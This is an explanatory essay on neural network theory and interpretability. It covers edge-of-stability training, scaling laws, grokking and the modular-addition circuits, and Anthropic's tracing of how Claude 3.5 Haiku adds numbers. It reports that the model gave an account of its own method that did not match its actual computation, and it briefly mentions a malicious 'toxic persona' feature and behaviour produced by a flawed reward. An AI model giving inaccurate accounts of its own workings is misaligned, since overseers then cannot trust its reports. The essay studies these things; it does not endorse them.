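In a bowl with constant curvature, gradient descent with learning rate η diverges if the curvature is above 2/η. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that when they trained networks on all the examples at once, the largest curvature usually rose to about 2/η and stayed there, whereas a cautious engineer would expect training to stay well below this limit or diverge. With a learning rate of 0.01, for example, the largest curvature would level off near 200.

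A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is ½λ(v)w², so that the curvature along one weight, w, depends on another weight, v. A step of gradient descent changes v by

Δv = −½ηλ′(v)w²

where λ′(v) is the rate at which the curvature rises with v. The minus sign means that v always moves towards lower curvature. While w is close to the bottom of the bowl, w² is tiny and the effect hardly matters. If the curvature passes 2/η, w starts to jump back and forth in growing steps, w² grows, and v moves faster towards flatter ground until the jumps die down.

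According to Simon and colleagues, a fuller version of this calculation now closely predicts the path that training takes in realistic networks. But it applies to training on all the examples at once, and researchers have not fully extended it to training on small random batches. They also can't yet explain why the curvature rises, except in simplified networks.

Theory also explains how one setting can change what a network learns without changing how well it fits. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. They multiplied the larger network's output by a constant. When the constant was 0.1, the weights into its hidden units grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. When it was 30, these weights barely moved, but the loss still fell. With a large multiplier, tiny changes in the weights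 are enough to correct the output. The calculations behind this result, which treat networks as infinitely wide, also led to the rules for carrying a learning rate from a small network to a large one.

Developers can predict some results without being able to explain them. Among models with similar designs, the final loss falls as a power of the computation used. If the exponent is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 0.89. Developers can therefore fit a curve to small models and forecast the loss of a large one. But there is not yet a theory for reliably calculating the exponent from the data and the design, and OpenAI could not have predicted the goblins from a forecast of the loss.

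Simon and colleagues respond to the objection that theorists have had decades. They point out that the most interesting systems are recent and unusually easy to measure. Researchers can record every weight, activation and slope, and repeat an experiment as often as their resources allow. This is a good reason to expect progress. But the paper's title is a forecast by people who work on the theory, and they say basic questions remain open, including why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent. They also expect such a theory to be too low-level to explain by itself what a model's internal activity means.

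### How a small network adds

The clearest results in interpretability concern modular addition, in which numbers wrap around, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add on a 113-hour clock. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

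A programmer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum was too large. The network had learned to use trigonometry. It represents each number as the position of a hand on a dial, recorded as a sine and a cosine. It then combines the two positions using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine, which together give the position of the hand after both turns. Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

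The number w sets how far the hand moves for each hour. On an ordinary dial with 113 marks, the hand would move one mark, and an answer wrong by 1 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. The network mainly used five dials, on which the hand moves 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks for each hour. On the first of these, an answer wrong by 1 scores only 0.71. But an answer wrong by 8 is 8 × 14 = 112 marks away, one mark short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The dial with 35-mark steps corrects this, because there the same answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.99. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

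Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the network. Removing everything from its output scores except the parts belonging to the five dials reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Removing any one of the five greatly increased the loss. The dials therefore pass Green's test, since each has a function and the network performs worse without it, even if removing a single unit might make no noticeable difference. The description isn't quite complete, because only 433 of the 512 units in the network's feedforward layer closely followed a simple formula for one dial. The other 79 fitted less well.

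The analysis also explained grokking, an odd feature of the training. The network soon got all its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low for thousands of passes before rising to almost 100% at around pass 10,000. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five dials at each stage, and found that the trigonometric method had been developing since about pass 1,400, while test accuracy was still low. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

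However, they couldn't have predicted the timing, because they chose what to measure by taking the finished network apart. They also note that the work took a lot of manual effort and that their measurements apply only to small networks on this one task.

Someone can know which algorithm a network uses without knowing why training produced it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) mentions a later proof that the trigonometric solution maximises the margin, the gap between the scores of the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Training with weight decay tends to favour large margins, because a network with a large margin can still separate the answers when its weights are small.

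### A different algorithm from a small change

Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar transformers to add numbers on a 59-hour clock. One had ordinary attention, which can vary with the input, and learned the method that Nanda had found. The researchers held attention constant in the other, which learned a method they call Pizza.

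The Pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and 2 and 8 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

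Finding the sum of two numbers from their midpoint on a dial fails when the numbers are opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, even though the sums are 8 and 10. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a 59-hour dial, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The network compensates by using several dials that fail on different pairs. It got 32.8% of the sums right with one dial and 91.4% with three.

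The change in design explains why the method changed. The trigonometric identity requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which variable attention makes easy. The Pizza method needs only absolute values, which rectified linear units can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues also found that gradually changing a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it abruptly from one method to the other, and that some networks learned neither method.

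A wrong explanation can fit a network's outputs fairly well. After the researchers isolated a single dial in the network that used the Pizza method, the formula for that method accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the formula for the other method accounted for about 75%. A researcher who had tested only the second formula might have reported a partial success.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* proposes that the different circuits for modular addition are all versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. If that is right, whether two networks have learned the same method depends partly on how detailed the description of the method is.

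Understanding a network depends on the mathematics used to analyze it, too. Small networks also learn modular multiplication, and for several years their method looked messy, with many frequencies in use at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that it looked messy because researchers were using a form of analysis suited to addition. Analysis suited to multiplication revealed a simple method that uses exponents to convert multiplication into addition.

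On a 7-hour clock, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 3² = 9, which is 2 on this clock, and 3³ = 27, which is 6, one can multiply 2 by 6 by adding the exponents 2 and 3. This gives 3⁵ = 243, which is 5 on the clock, as is 2 × 6 = 12. This is a neat interpretability result from 2026, but the researchers already knew exactly what function the network computed and could draw on the mathematics of such clocks, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of conversation.

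### How a language model adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. The researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features, similar to those from a sparse autoencoder. They then traced which features affected which others as the model produced an answer.

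Researchers found two parallel paths for the sum 36 + 59. One estimated the size of the answer. The other used only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Only one number close to the estimate ends in 5, so the two paths together gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. This was not the method they had seen inside it. According to Anthropic, the model learned to describe arithmetic from people's written explanations, but had to develop its own method of doing arithmetic during training. A model can therefore give a good explanation of how to do a task that is wrong about how the model itself does it.

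The study reports that its method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were successes. The substitute reproduces only part of the model's computation and doesn't explain why attention goes to one word rather than another. Understanding how the model processes a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours.

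Other work on language models has mostly looked for features that affect behaviour, without trying to recover a whole algorithm. Researchers can know that the "toxic persona" feature makes malicious answers more likely, for example, without knowing how the model composes a particular answer. Hase and colleagues' finding about edited facts also applies here, because changing an answer doesn't show where it normally comes from.

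Simon and colleagues, who are sympathetic to interpretability, describe the field as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Its practitioners often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activations, that a computation is located in a small part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Nobody yet knows in general when these assumptions hold, and researchers haven't agreed on what a feature is.

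The most complete account of a larger network in 2026 was of the Breakout network, whose weights GPT-6 Astra had written to carry out an explicit strategy. Knowing that strategy made the network easier to explain, but researchers studying a trained network have no such strategy to start from.

### Grown, not built

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", a saying he credited to his co-founder Chris Olah. The shorter version, "grown, not built", is now a common way to explain why developers don't fully understand their own models.

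The saying is right about the weights. Nobody programmed Nanda's network to use trigonometry or Claude to add along two paths, and researchers found these methods by looking for them after training. The saying also fits how people usually correct a model. They change the training conditions and train it further, as a gardener changes the soil or the light.

But the comparison understates how much the designers choose. Dreyfus and Dreyfus listed some of these choices in 1992, including which features describe a situation, how to encode them, which cases to train on and which learning rule to use. Today's developers also write the rewards. Zhong and colleagues changed the algorithm that a network learned by changing one part of its design, whereas a gardener doesn't design the seed. The past-tense network's childlike errors came from the order in which its designers introduced the verbs, and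 the goblins came from a reward that somebody at OpenAI created. Describing such results as growth can make the results of design decisions look accidental.

The comparison with gardening also leaves out how much control developers have over their experiments. They can save a network at any stage, copy it exactly, remove one part and run it again on the same input, which no gardener can do with a plant. They can often use smaller networks to predict a larger network's final loss and a suitable learning rate for it. But these predictions cover only averages and settings, so developers generally still have to run a model to find out how it will answer an unusual prompt.
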